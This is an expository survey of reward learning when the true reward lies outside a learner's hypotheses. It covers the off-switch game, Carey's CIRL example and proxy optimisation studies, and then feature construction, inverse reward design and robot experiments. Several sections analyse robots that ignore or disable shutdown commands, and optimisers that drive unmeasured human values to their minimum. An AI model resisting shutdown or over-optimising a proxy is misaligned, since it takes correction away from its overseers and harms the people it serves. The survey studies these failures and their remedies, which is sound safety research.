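Most guarantees about Bayesian learners assume that the truth has some prior probability, a condition called realisability. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) write in *Embedded Agency* that game theorists call the same idea a "grain of truth", which they credit to Kalai and Lehrer (1993). The condition is harder to meet in games, because each player's prior has to cover an opponent who is also reasoning about that player.

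One guarantee survives without it. Let $\pi(h)$ be the prior probability of candidate $h$ and $h(e)$ the probability that $h$ gave to all the evidence so far. The learner's own probability for the evidence is the sum of $\pi(h)\,h(e)$ over all candidates, so it can't be less than any one of those terms. Taking logarithms,

$$-\ln P(e) \;\le\; -\ln h(e) + \ln\frac{1}{\pi(h)}$$

The left-hand side is the learner's total prediction error, measured by how low a probability it assigned to what happened. This error exceeds any candidate's by at most a fixed amount, however long learning continues. With two equally likely candidates, that amount is $\ln 2$, about 0.69.

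This guarantee is good for a weather forecaster but poor for a reward learner, because it covers only predictions and compares the learner only with its own candidates. Demski and Garrabrant note that without realisability, the learner's probabilities can oscillate forever, events it gives a 90% probability may not happen nine times in ten, and its estimates of hidden quantities may be bad. A reward function is a hidden quantity, because the robot never observes it and has to infer it from choices. In the 54% example, the learner predicts almost as well as its better candidate, as guaranteed, but is wrong about which option she prefers.

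### A shutdown command that carries no information

Researchers have proposed that uncertainty about rewards gives an AI system a reason to let people switch it off. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider a robot that tries to maximise a person's utility without knowing what that utility is, and that treats her use of the switch as evidence about it.

Suppose a robot's plan is worth 10 points to a person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Carrying it out is worth 2 points on average, and shutting down is worth nothing. If she knows whether the plan is good or bad, she will stop it only if it is bad, so letting her decide is worth $0.6 \times 10 = 6$ points. The robot therefore does best by leaving its off switch alone. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), a robot facing a fully rational person likewise never disables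 the switch. If the person sometimes makes mistakes, the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain about what she wants.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how an error in the reward function can remove this incentive. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a robot works for a person, and only the person knows the reward. In Carey's game, the robot chooses between a safe route worth 1 point and a risky route worth $2 - 52\theta$ points, where $\theta$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The risky route is therefore worth either 2 or −50. The person knows $\theta$ and gives orders, and the robot is supposed to infer $\theta$ from them. But in one robot out of ten, a programmer has made a sign error, so the formula is $2 + 52\theta$.

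For the faulty robot, the risky route is worth 2 or 54, both more than 1, so it takes that route whatever she orders. One time in twenty, the robot is faulty and $\theta$ is 1, and she loses 50 points, which lowers the average by 2.5. No outcome is worth more than 2 to her, so the average is at most $0.95 \times 2 - 2.5 = -0.6$, and she would do better not to use the robot.

The example can be extended with a shutdown button along the risky route. When $\theta$ is 1, she orders the robot to shut down, which is worth 0. The faulty robot calculates that carrying on is worth 2 or 54, depending on $\theta$, so it carries on. It treats her order as evidence only about $\theta$. Under its formula, shutting down is a mistake at both values of $\theta$, so it can only interpret the order as a slip, which is equally likely at both. Her order therefore leaves its probabilities unchanged, just as the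 woman's answer about cup positions A and B left the coffee robot's unchanged.

The theorems that guarantee good behaviour assume that the robot has the correct posterior over $\theta$, that is, the right probabilities given what it has seen. Carey cites two of them. One, by Milli and colleagues (2017), shows that a robot with the correct posterior never does worse on average by departing from its orders. The other, from *The Off-Switch Game*, is similar but more specific. The faulty robot's posterior is wrong and stays wrong because the true reward is not among the hypotheses it can consider, which is a failure of realisability. When $\theta$ is 1, the risky route is worth −50, but the robot can consider only the values 2 and 54.

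Carey tries several fixes. If programmers hard-code the robot to obey the shutdown order, the person can order the safe route first and then shut down any robot that went the other way, which earns 0.9 points on average. But if there is a way around the button, a faulty robot will take it. Programmers can offer a large reward for shutting down, but then the working robots shut down too. If they instead make the reward for shutting down equal to what the robot expects from carrying on at the button, the result depends on whether the detour slightly lowers or raises the robot's reward.

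Carey chose the payoffs and the rate of faults, so we can't use the game to estimate how often a real system would ignore its operators. The game does show that uncertainty protects people only against errors that some value of $\theta$ describes. Carey prefers a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately and that still works when the prior or the reward function is wrong.

### Leaving out something people value

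A robot with an incomplete reward may do little harm while it is optimising weakly. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study what happens as it optimises harder. In their model, a person cares about $L$ attributes of the world, and her utility $U$ rises with each of them. Because resources are limited, the state of the world $s$ must satisfy $C(s) \le 0$, where $C$ also rises with each attribute. Each attribute has a minimum value. The robot maximises a proxy that rises with some of the attributes and does not depend on the rest.

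Their first theorem is that if the robot's optimisation settles on a final state, every ignored attribute is at its lowest possible value there. The proof is that if an ignored attribute were any higher, the robot could lower it and use the freed resources to raise an attribute included in its reward.

They illustrate the model with a recommender system whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The designers measure only revenue and engagement quality. Suppose these two start at 3 each and the other two at 6.4 each, for a utility of 18.8. As the system shifts resources towards the measured pair, utility first rises to 20, when all four are at 5. It then falls to 14.1, when the measured pair are at 7.07 each and the other two are at zero.

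Their second theorem shows that the loss can be arbitrarily large if, for every level of utility $u$, the states that satisfy the constraint and have utility of at least $u$ form a compact set. Roughly, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than $u$. Under this condition, for any such proxy and any level $u$, however low, utility eventually falls to $u$ or below, provided that the lowest possible value of some ignored attribute is low enough. Without compactness, the guarantee fails.

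An example in Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* shows how much the proviso about lowest values matters. Utility is $x + y$, where the attributes $x$ and $y$ can't go below zero and must satisfy $2^x + 2^y \le 20$. A robot that maximises $x$ alone ends at about $x = 4.25$ and $y = 0$, for a utility of about 4.25. That is a loss for someone who started at $(3, 3)$ and a small gain for someone who started at $(2, 2)$. If $y$ could fall to −100, the robot would end with a utility of about −96. The compactness condition is the same in all of these cases, so we can't tell from it alone whether proxy optimisation will leave anyone worse off than before.

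Neth also objects that compactness excludes any utility function with a lower bound, even though optimising a proxy can still do damage when utility is bounded below. He suggests replacing compactness with a condition he calls Actual Balance, which requires that some ignored attribute is currently above its minimum and that every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the current state. Together with the first theorem, this implies that fully optimising the proxy makes things worse than they were at the start. The condition holds at $(3, 3)$ and fails at $(2, 2)$. I find Actual Balance more useful than compactness because people can judge whether it holds in a particular case without knowing the whole utility function.

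The coffee robot meets these assumptions if the table is small. Past a certain point, moving the cup further from the laptop brings it closer to the woman, and a robot that scores only the distance from the laptop will keep moving the cup towards her until no space is left between them.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. If the robot holds every ignored attribute constant, gains on the proxy are gains in utility, but it then has to protect things nobody told it about. Alternatively, people can keep replacing the proxy. They define the sensitivity of an attribute as

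$$\frac{\partial U/\partial s_i}{\partial C/\partial s_i}$$

which is how much utility a little more of it brings per unit of resources. If the proxy always covers the most sensitive attributes and the robot wastes nothing, small steps are sure to help. Neth replies that choosing those attributes requires measuring all of them, along with true utility, and that people use proxies because they can't.

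A proxy can still fail after the missing attribute is added. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies proxies that rise with every attribute people value but trade the attributes off differently than people do. Suppose a restaurant's AI system is rewarded for both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. The owner may want a compromise, but some proxy of this kind is highest when the system serves as many meals as possible and satisfaction is at its lowest. In general, optimising such a proxy can reduce utility to any level found on the frontier, the set of states where no attribute can rise without another falling.

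Close agreement on average does not rule out a disaster either. In another of their examples, a system controls two railway switches, which gives four possible states. People value three of them at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the fourth, a crash, at 0. If the system maximises a proxy that matches the first three values but gives the crash a 1, it will choose the crash. For a continuous world, Cross and colleagues prove that a proxy this bad exists for any required level of agreement short of perfect. They construct it by adding a thin spike to the true function at its worst point.

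Cross and colleagues point out that the existence of such proxies doesn't show how often training produces them, and a thin spike at the worst possible point is an unnatural thing to learn. They suggest limiting the optimisation instead, for example with a quantiliser, which picks at random from the top-scoring fraction of options. In the railway example, picking from the top half would cause a crash half the time and give an average value of 0.45, which is better than a certain crash but still bad.

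### Adding "none of these"

An obvious fix is to add the hypothesis that all the learner's candidates are wrong. This hypothesis does not specify any probabilities, so the designer has to supply them.

Suppose the designer adds a hypothesis that no candidate is right, and assumes that in that case each choice is a coin toss. This just adds one more candidate, which is that the person chooses at random. With equal priors and 100 choices, the new hypothesis beats the candidate at 0.4 by about 8 to 1 for the person who picks A half the time. But for someone who picks A 80% of the time, it loses to the candidate at 0.7 by about 18 million to 1, although 0.7 is also wrong.

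A more flexible version averages over every possible probability of choosing A. It overtakes the candidate at 0.7 within about 100 choices, and after 1,000, of which 800 are for A, it leads by about 5 billion to 1, so it can detect that the candidates are wrong. With repeated questions, it would also detect the coffee robot's problem. Every setting of the weights makes the woman equally likely to choose position A or B, so each gives ten choices of B in a row a probability of 1 in 1,024.

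However, the hypothesis does not predict any other choice. If each pair of positions has its own unknown probability, ten answers about A and B imply nothing about a third position, just as the unrestricted learner could classify only the days it had seen. The robot learns that something is missing, but not what it is. This can still be useful, because a robot can respond by learning less from a correction that none of its candidates explains.

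Milli and colleagues proposed that a robot should obey orders for a while, check how well its model predicts them, and defer permanently if the model predicts badly. Carey describes a case in which even this check fails, because the robot's programmers have mistakenly merged a good action and a bad one into a single action. The person always chooses the good action. The robot records the merged action every time, predicts it perfectly, and passes the check. It then performs the bad action, which means that it never shuts down if shutting down is the good action.

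### Including every computable hypothesis

Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction, from the 1960s, takes the opposite approach and includes everything a computer could calculate. It gives each $\ell$-bit program for a universal computer a prior weight of $2^{-\ell}$, the probability of producing that program by tossing coins, so shorter programs get more weight. The woman's wish about her body is then in the set, as long as the robot senses where she is.

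The prediction-error guarantee now covers every computable predictor. If the best program for predicting her choices is 1,000 bits long, the learner's total error exceeds that program's by at most 1,000 bits, however many choices it predicts. But predicting yes-or-no answers by tossing a coin adds only one bit of error per answer, so for the first 1,000 answers the guarantee is no better than the one for a coin toss.

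No computer can carry out this procedure exactly. Doing so would require determining which programs eventually produce an output and which run forever, and Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can decide this for all programs. Good prediction also doesn't guarantee good action. Demski and Garrabrant observe that the existing proofs that AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent that plans using Solomonoff's prior, acts well again assume realisability.

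The answer also depends heavily on the prior. Cross and colleagues considered using a preference for simple functions to estimate how likely a catastrophic proxy is, but concluded that the choice of universal computer can make the probability of any given function as large or as small as one likes.

Even a perfect prediction of someone's behaviour would not tell us what she wants, which is a separate problem from a missing reward. Suppose the woman always picks B. She may prefer B and choose well, prefer A and reliably choose badly, or have no preference and a habit of saying B. All three accounts predict the same choices. Armstrong and Mindermann showed in 2018 that behaviour alone can't settle such cases for people who are not fully rational, and that preferring simple explanations doesn't help, since the wrong accounts can be as simple as the right one. Skalse and Abate ask which errors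 in the model of behaviour a learner can tolerate. For example, a wrong value of $\beta$ in the Boltzmann model only multiplies all the rewards by a constant and leaves their order unchanged. Correcting larger errors requires knowledge about how people choose, which a larger candidate set does not supply.

### Working with sets of distributions

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced infra-Bayesianism in 2020 to weaken the realisability assumption. An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis assigns a single probability to each possible observation. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, so it can specify some things and leave others open. For example, the hypothesis "she picks A between 40% and 70% of the time" is true of someone who picks A half the time, while the separate candidates 0.4 and 0.7 are both false.

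The agent scores each plan by its expected result under the worst distribution in the set, and chooses the plan that scores highest. The truth only has to lie inside one of the agent's sets, but the guarantee is weaker. If the agent can learn which set applies, it will do about as well as that set allows in the worst case. Updating is also more complicated, because the agent must keep track of what it stood to gain or lose in events that didn't happen, or it will abandon plans that it had good reason to make.

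In its basic form, the theory assumes that the agent has the right utility function and is uncertain about its environment. To apply the theory to a missing reward, the agent would have to be uncertain about the reward. Suppose the coffee robot allows for any penalty from 0 to 10 points for bringing the cup within 30 cm of a person, and the short route past her earns 3 points more than the long route before any penalty. In the worst case, the short route scores 7 points less, so the robot takes the long route and doesn't learn whether she minds.

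But someone had to tell the robot that closeness to people might matter. If the designer didn't know what was missing and allowed for a penalty of up to 10 points on any route, the worst case would take 10 points off every route. The robot would then choose as it did before, by height and distance from the laptop.

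## Simulated tasks that require recombined features or new situations

In a simulation, the experimenter writes the true reward function, generates behaviour from it and checks what the learner recovered. This check is impossible with real people because their true reward functions are unknown. But the experimenter also chooses the learner's inputs, so a simulated learner has usually received, in some form, all the information it needs.

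### Speeding in the right lane

A driver on a simulated highway may like to go fast, except in the right lane. No weighted sum of "fast" and "right lane" can express this preference, for the same reason that none could express an objection to a cup that is both high and near the laptop. *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Popović and Koltun, 2010) presents FIRL, a program that builds the missing conjunction. FIRL receives the driver's example paths, a model of how the cars move, and a large collection of simple properties, called component features, such as "speed 1" or "middle lane". It then repeats two steps.

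In the first step, FIRL assigns each state its own reward so that the driver's actions are the best available. Many sets of rewards would do this, so FIRL chooses the one closest to what its current features can express. In the second step, it fits a decision tree to these rewards. The tree splits the states by one component feature at a time until the states at the end of each branch have similar rewards. A branch that runs through "speed 4" and then "right lane" contains only the states where both hold, so it is a conjunction. The branches become the features for the next round.

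Levine and colleagues compared FIRL with several other learners. These are the scores for the driver who avoids speeding in the right lane:

| Learner | Wrongly predicted actions | Distance from the driver's feature averages | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The driver herself | 0% | 0 | 2.41 |
| FIRL | 22.9% | 0.025 | 2.31 |
| MMPBoost, started from one speed feature | 24.1% | 0.088 | 2.41 |
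| MMPBoost | 27.2% | 0.113 | 1.07 |
| Maximum margin planning | 27.0% | 0.111 | 1.07 |
| Abbeel and Ng's method | 38.6% | 0.202 | 1.05 |
| Random reward | 42.7% | 0.220 | 1.05 |

Maximum margin planning only sets weights on the supplied features, and its car soon slows to the lowest speed. MMPBoost also recombines features by training decision trees to distinguish the driver's path from its own and adding the trees as new features. It does no better, which Levine and colleagues attribute to the many irrelevant features that it cannot discard. When they started it with a single speed feature they knew was relevant, it matched the driver's average speed exactly, but its car still sometimes sped in the right lane. Someone who checked only the average speed would have thought it had learned what the driver wanted.

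FIRL's conjunctions also transfer to new roads. Levine and colleagues claim this only for environments "on which the component features are well defined", which is a restrictive condition. If children cross the new road and no component feature represents them, no conjunction of features for lanes, speeds and police cars can make the car slow down for them.

### Letting the data set the number of conjunctions

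FIRL's tree puts each state at the end of exactly one branch, so each state has only one constructed feature, which can make the list of features long. *Bayesian Nonparametric Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Choi and Kim, 2013) lets conjunctions of features overlap, adds up their contributions to the reward, and does not fix their number in advance.

Choi and Kim's program starts from yes-or-no "atomic" features. A conjunction can include an atomic feature, include its negation or leave it out, so $M$ atomic features allow up to $3^M$ conjunctions. Their prior over these conjunctions uses the Indian buffet process, which is usually described in terms of customers choosing dishes. Here the customers are the atomic features and the dishes are the conjunctions. Each customer in turn takes an existing dish with a probability that grows with the number of earlier customers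 who took it, and may also add a few new dishes. The prior therefore favours a small number of conjunctions without fixing the number in advance.

The program then searches by randomly adding, removing or negating an atomic feature in a conjunction, proposing a new conjunction, or adjusting a weight. It is more likely to keep changes that better explain the expert's behaviour. Deigan described this kind of learner in his reply to Fodor, and the same limit applies here. The search can reach any conjunction of the atomic features, but nothing else.

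They tested it in "objectworld", a 32 × 32 grid with coloured objects scattered over it. Each atomic feature has the form "the nearest object of colour $i$ is less than $j$ cells away", which gives 128 features for four colours. The true reward is 1 for being less than three cells from colour 1 and less than two from colour 2. It is −2 for being that close to colour 1 but not to colour 2, and 0 everywhere else. The program found four conjunctions where FIRL needed 21:

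| Weight | Conjunction |
|---|---|
| 8.61 | near colour 1 and near colour 2 |
| −11.53 | near colour 1 and not near colour 2 |
| −7.29 | near colour 1, not near colour 2, and less than nine cells from colour 3 |
| 0.51 | not less than nine cells from colour 3 |

The first two are the conjunctions in the true reward, and the other two involve a colour that has no effect on it. In cells near colour 1 and away from colour 2, the learned penalty is about 18.8 if colour 3 is within nine cells and about 11 if it isn't, although the true penalty is the same in both cases. An agent would avoid these cells either way, so the mistake probably changes few of its decisions. Choi and Kim measured how much reward an agent loses by following the learned function instead of the true one, both in the original grids and in new ones with the objects moved. Their program lost less than FIRL, and it still did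 when the expert acted at random a fifth of the time.

They also tried real data, 500 trips by ten San Francisco taxis over a network of 20,531 road segments. Nobody knows the drivers' true reward, so the test was to predict their turns and routes:

| Method | Correct turns | Correct share of route |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest path | 77.1% | 32.9% |
| Maximum entropy, atomic features only | 80.3% | 42.8% |
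| Weights set from how often drivers met each feature | 83.8% | 43.4% |
| Bayesian learner, atomic features only | 85.0% | 46.9% |
| Choi and Kim's program | 86.3% | 48.7% |

Here, the learner that recombined features beat the best learner without recombination by 1.3 percentage points on turns and 1.8 on routes, though the gain on routes was less than two standard errors. The gains may be small because these drivers' preferences seem to have needed conjunctions much less than did the rewards the experimenters wrote for the highway and objectworld. Six of the nine learned features are a single atomic feature or the negation of one, and "hard left turn" has the largest penalty.

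Choi and Kim call it "a small assumption" that a domain expert has supplied every atomic feature that might matter. This is plausible for the taxis, but it assumes away the coffee robot's problem, which was that its designer left out distance from the woman's body.

### Smooth functions instead of conjunctions

A learner can also avoid building a list of new features. Levine, Popović and Koltun, in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes* (2011), treat the reward as an unknown function of the supplied features and assume that similar states have similar rewards. They measure similarity with

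$$k(x_i, x_j) = \beta \exp\Big(-\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_m \lambda_m (x_{im} - x_{jm})^2\Big)$$

where $x_{im}$ is the value of feature $m$ in state $i$. Here $\beta$ sets the overall size of the rewards, and $\lambda_m$ sets how much feature $m$ matters. If $\lambda_m$ is zero, two states can differ in that feature as much as they like and still count as alike. The program learns the rewards and the $\lambda$s together from the expert's actions, with a penalty that pushes the $\lambda$s of unhelpful features towards zero.

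In Levine and colleagues' version of objectworld, which had the same kind of reward and extra colours as distractions, 16 example paths were enough to learn a reward that performed as well as the true one, including in new grids. FIRL did worse. They attribute this to the imperfect expert, since FIRL assumes that every demonstrated action is optimal. In Choi and Kim's tests, the Gaussian-process method matched their own method in objectworld with an optimal expert and did slightly better on the highway. However, it returns a surface over the features, which is harder to interpret than a rule such as "near colour 1 and near colour 2".

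The method can fit any smooth function of its inputs, but it does not add new inputs, so it still could not tell cup positions A and B apart. It also cannot learn the effect of a feature that never varied in training. If no training grid contained lava, a lava feature can't help explain what the expert did, so the penalty pushes its $\lambda$ towards zero, and the learned reward will not account for lava when it appears.

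Since then, many researchers have used neural networks, which form their own internal features but are hard to inspect. *Learning Transparent Reward Models via Unsupervised Feature Selection* (2024) returns to readable rewards, using a method that automatically selects relevant features from the state of a simulated control system. The method doesn't need a hand-picked list of features, but it still needs a description of the state.

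### Lava that the designer forgot

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of Alice, who programs a robot to reach a target, preferring dirt paths to grass. She tests it only on land without lava. Her reward function is a proxy for what she wants, and the paper proposes that the robot treat it as evidence about how to behave in places like the ones she had in mind. The robot should not infer from the absence of lava that Alice is indifferent to it.

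Formally, this is the Boltzmann choice model again, with Alice choosing among reward functions she could have written:

$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*) \propto \exp(\beta\, w^* \cdot \tilde\varphi)$$

Here $\tilde w$ are the weights Alice wrote, $w^*$ are the weights that describe what she really wants, and $\tilde\varphi$ are the average feature totals that a robot following $\tilde w$ would collect in the training environment. She is likely to write a proxy if it leads to good behaviour there. Since the training environment has no lava, the lava total is zero whatever she writes. The true lava weight is therefore multiplied by zero in every term, and the robot's beliefs about it don't change. The coffee robot learned nothing from the woman's choice between A and B for the same reason. In Alice's case, the robot is right to learn nothing about lava, because the function she wrote contains no information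 about it.

Being uncertain about lava is not enough to make the robot avoid it. If the robot assigns equal probability to lava being good or bad, the lava has no effect on average, and a robot that maximises expected reward will take any short cut across it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot choose the path with the highest worst-case reward across the sampled weights, much like the rule that sent the infra-Bayesian coffee robot the long way round.

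"Inverse Reward Design" tested its method in grids called Lavaland. The training grids were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and 5% of each test grid was lava. In the easier condition, the robot had a feature for each terrain, including lava, and it entered lava less often than a robot that took the designer's proxy reward literally. In a variant, the robot had two sensors that agreed about every terrain in training, but in the test, one sensor read lava as grass and the other read it as the target. The training grids could not show which sensor the designer cared about, so the robot acted cautiously and headed for a target that both sensors recognised.

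In the harder condition, the robot had no terrain features, only 50 noisy numbers produced by each terrain, and it never learned which terrain had produced them. When Alice's proxy was a linear function of those numbers, fitted to 1,000 examples of dirt, grass and target, the cautious robot avoided lava about as well as in the easier condition. When the proxy used a classifier that sorted every cell into dirt, grass or target, all the methods did much worse. The classifier could label a lava cell as the target before the robot began reasoning about rewards.

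The 50 numbers matter more than they may seem to. Roughly speaking, three known terrains pin down only three combinations of the 50 weights, so many candidates remain that fit the training data and disagree about lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that the method would probably fail if the robot saw only the red, green and blue values of each cell. A case with pure colours illustrates the danger. Let the target be yellow (1, 1, 0), grass green (0, 1, 0) and lava red (1, 0, 0). Yellow is red plus green, so under any linear reward

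$$R(\text{red}) = R(\text{yellow}) - R(\text{green})$$

With Alice's values of 1 for the target and −0.2 for grass, lava scores 1.2. Every candidate that rewards the target and penalises grass must give lava a higher score than the target. The worst-case score over these candidates is as wrong as the average, so the robot walks into the lava without showing any uncertainty.

Even where the method works, the robot learns only that Alice's reward function doesn't cover lava, not that lava is bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that it would avoid an unexpected pot of gold for the same reason. They hope robots will use this uncertainty to ask the designer questions. In later studies, people taught robots the missing features directly.

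### Options the person never had

A robot can also assume a fixed list of the options a person was choosing from. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, describe a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its bright wrapping caught her eye. She never noticed the cheaper, larger packet beside it. A robot that assumes she compared the two will conclude that she likes bright wrapping and high prices.

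Suppose a person dislikes lava and loses one point for each lava cell she crosses. Her only routes cross six or seven lava cells, and she takes the one with six. A robot initially thinks she is equally likely to like or dislike lava. If it knows her options and uses the Boltzmann model with $\beta = 1$, it finds "she dislikes lava" 2.7 times as likely as "she likes lava". Now suppose the robot wrongly believes that her options were to cross zero, two or six cells. Six is the worst of these for someone who dislikes lava, so the odds become about 450 to 1 that she likes it, even though the correct reward function is among the robot's candidates.

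Freedman and colleagues simulated such errors in four grids, always with the true reward among the candidates. They measured regret, which is how much less reward a robot earns than one that knows the person's real options. Reaching the goal was worth 2 points.

| The robot's list of options | Best option | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Too short | on both lists | 0.04 |
| Too long | on both lists | −0.04 |
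| Partly overlapping | on both lists | −0.001 |
| Too long | only on the robot's list | 0.23 |
| Partly overlapping | only on the robot's list | 2.06 |

The median regret was zero in every row, and the large mean in the last row comes from a few cases with very high regret, the worst at 24.7 points. In those cases the person's choice could be the worst thing on the robot's list, as in the calculation above. The first two means mirror each other because exchanging the two lists turns each case of one kind into a case of the other. With 24 runs per row and a standard deviation of 0.49, neither mean differs clearly from zero.

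Freedman and colleagues chose most of the lists at random, which they admit is unrealistic. In one more natural case, the person considered only routes that ended at the goal, because that is how people understand "goal". The robot assumed that she had also considered stopping elsewhere and avoiding the lava altogether, and it lost 0.67 points as a result. They advise making the robot's list too long rather than too short. This helps but may not be enough. In the lava calculation, adding the seven-cell route to the robot's list reduces the odds for the wrong conclusion from 450 to 1 to about 120 to 1.

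### When a feature comes apart

Lavaland's two sensors gave matching readings on every training cell but different readings on lava. Stuart Armstrong, a mathematician who works on AI safety, called this kind of breakdown "model splintering" in 2020. A feature that refers to one thing in familiar situations could refer to several in a new one. If the woman with the coffee always sits in the same chair, "distance from the woman" and "distance from the chair" are the same feature in the robot's data. When she stands up, the two distances differ, and the robot has to decide which one its reward was about. Armstrong calls it "concept extrapolation" when the robot makes that decision as people would want.

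The usual test is CoinRun, a simple video game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced. A character starts at the left of each level and dodges obstacles to reach a coin at the far right, and only the coin earns a reward. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that when experimenters trained an agent this way and then moved the coin, the agent still ran skilfully to the end of the level and often missed the coin.

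These agents learn how to act and have no separate reward model, so CoinRun is indirect evidence about reward learning. As with the laptop on the shelf, the goal is still underdetermined, because "get the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" earn the same score on every training level and the network can learn either. Neural reward models for text can similarly learn what people value or spurious cues that accompany it.

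Training on more varied levels solves this version of the problem. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that placing the training coins at random within the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. This fix is easy to apply, but designers have no reason to try it unless they suspect that the agent is confusing the coin with its position.

The paper *CoinRun* (2023) describes an attempt to do without that hint. Its agent, ACE ("Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation"), trained with rewards on the ordinary levels, then kept learning in the test levels without reward information. The paper reports that ACE generalised to the correct goal. Unrewarded levels can show an agent that the coin and the right-hand end are separate, but not which of them earned the reward, so the algorithm has to rely on some assumption to choose between them. Success in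 one game with one known rival goal is weak evidence that the same assumption would pick what people want elsewhere.

### Predicting which goal an agent will learn

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, ask whether one can predict such choices from an agent's training. They trained 298 agents in small mazes to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Some agents then trained on a second goal, and some also saw a distractor object. They then tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, including colours and shapes it had never seen, and recorded which object it reached first.

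For agents trained without distractors, a single score for each object, fitted to some of an agent's choices, correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often in 90% of the remaining pairs. Shape usually affected the agents' choices more than colour did. Goals from the first stage of training still affected their choices after the second stage.

Brown and Young explain these patterns with a simple model in which an object's value is the sum of its features' values. Training on a goal raises the goal's total value to a fixed level, and features that the network learns more easily get a larger share of the increase.

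Suppose the fixed level is 2 and all features are equally easy to learn. Training on a red cross gives 1 to "red" and 1 to "cross". If the agent then trains on a red ring, "red" already contributes 1, so the remaining 1 is split equally, raising "red" to 1.5 and "ring" to 0.5. Offered a black cross and a black ring, the agent should prefer the cross, although the ring was its most recent goal. If shape were four times as easy to learn as colour, the first stage would give 1.6 to "cross" and 0.4 to "red".

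The full model also allows training on one feature to change the value of another. It has 57 parameters for all 298 agents, while each agent's network has 4.8 million. It predicted the preferences of agents trained in two stages when fitted only to agents trained in one. A version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so order explains less of the variation than the worked example might suggest. Brown and Young used one type of network and one training method, and ran each agent's training only once.

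The mazes also never required a conjunction of features. In training, the goal appeared either alone or with one distractor that differed from it in colour, shape or both, so one well-chosen feature was always enough to find it. Where there was no distractor, an agent could have earned every reward by going to whatever object it saw. The driver who speeds everywhere except in the right lane would be a harder test of a model that adds up the values of single features.

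## Robot studies in which a person supplies what is missing

When a person pushes a robot and none of the robot's features explains the push, she usually knows what she meant and is there to be asked. Andreea Bobu, Anca Dragan and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, have built robots that make use of this. The robot first checks whether any of its candidates explains what the person did. If none does, it asks her to show it the missing feature.

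### How competent does she look?

In the Boltzmann model, $\beta$ measures how reliably a person chooses. Designers usually fix it in advance, but Bobu and colleagues proposed in 2018 that the robot should estimate it from what the person does.

Suppose she can take five routes, which score 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 under one candidate. If she takes the route that scores 3, her choice is most probable when $\beta$ is about 0.57. If she takes the route that scores 2, her choice is most probable when $\beta$ is zero, because that score is only average and any positive $\beta$ makes the choice less probable. The best value is also zero for the two worst routes.

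If her real wish is among the candidates, she should look fairly competent under at least one of them. If she seems to choose at random under every candidate, the candidates may be leaving out what she cares about. In 2020, Bobu and colleagues turned this idea into a general method in which the robot keeps a joint probability for the weights and $\beta$:

$$P(w, \beta \mid c) \propto P(c \mid w, \beta)\,P(w, \beta)$$

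Doubling all the weights has the same effect on the predictions as doubling $\beta$, so the method only considers weight vectors of length one. Otherwise the robot couldn't compare $\beta$ across candidates.

At $\beta = 0$, every candidate gives her choice the same probability, so the choice carries no information about the weights. A robot that concludes that $\beta$ is close to zero therefore leaves its weights almost unchanged. A robot with a fixed $\beta$ cannot discount her choices in this way, and with enough data it becomes nearly certain of the wrong candidate that best predicts them. A robot that estimates $\beta$ can also stop and ask what she meant when the most probable $\beta$ is below some threshold for every setting of the weights.

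### Twelve people and a cup of coffee

To test the method on demonstrations, Bobu and colleagues had twelve people guide a real seven-jointed robot arm by hand to move a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot evaluated movements using three features: how efficiently the arm moved, its distance from the table, and its closeness to the laptop. It considered 19 settings of the feature weights and nine values of $\beta$ from 0.01 to 100.

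When the participants kept the cup away from the laptop, the robot inferred the correct weights with a high $\beta$ from ten of the twelve demonstrations. When they kept it away from their own bodies, which the robot had no feature for, the probability spread over all the weights at the lowest values of $\beta$. This was the intended pattern, and combining all twelve demonstrations made it stronger.

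Two further cases went less well. In one, the participants again protected their bodies but started from a different position, and some of the routes that avoided the body also avoided the laptop. The robot concluded with high confidence from one of these routes that the person cared about the laptop. Other participants took a short route that ignored the laptop, and one such demonstration left the robot with low confidence in every explanation. When the robot used all twelve demonstrations, it still favoured the explanation that people were avoiding the laptop, but with less confidence than when they really were.

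In the other case, the robot had the right feature but nearly failed to identify it. Participants were supposed to keep the cup close to the table. The robot's feature added up the distance from the table along the whole path, so the best path went straight down and then along the tabletop. Most people lowered the cup gradually instead, because that is a more natural movement. A single demonstration therefore did not clearly indicate the right weights, but all twelve demonstrations together did.

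### Estimating β from a single push

Updating a joint probability over all the weights is too slow while someone is pushing the arm. For corrections, Bobu and colleagues therefore assume that a person first decides which feature values she wants and then looks for an easy push that produces them. All pushes that lead to the same feature values have the same reward, apart from the effort. The weights therefore cancel out of the comparison, and the robot can estimate $\beta$ without knowing them. After an approximation, the most probable value is

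$$\hat\beta = \frac{k}{2\left(\lVert u\rVert^2 - \lVert u^*\rVert^2\right)}$$

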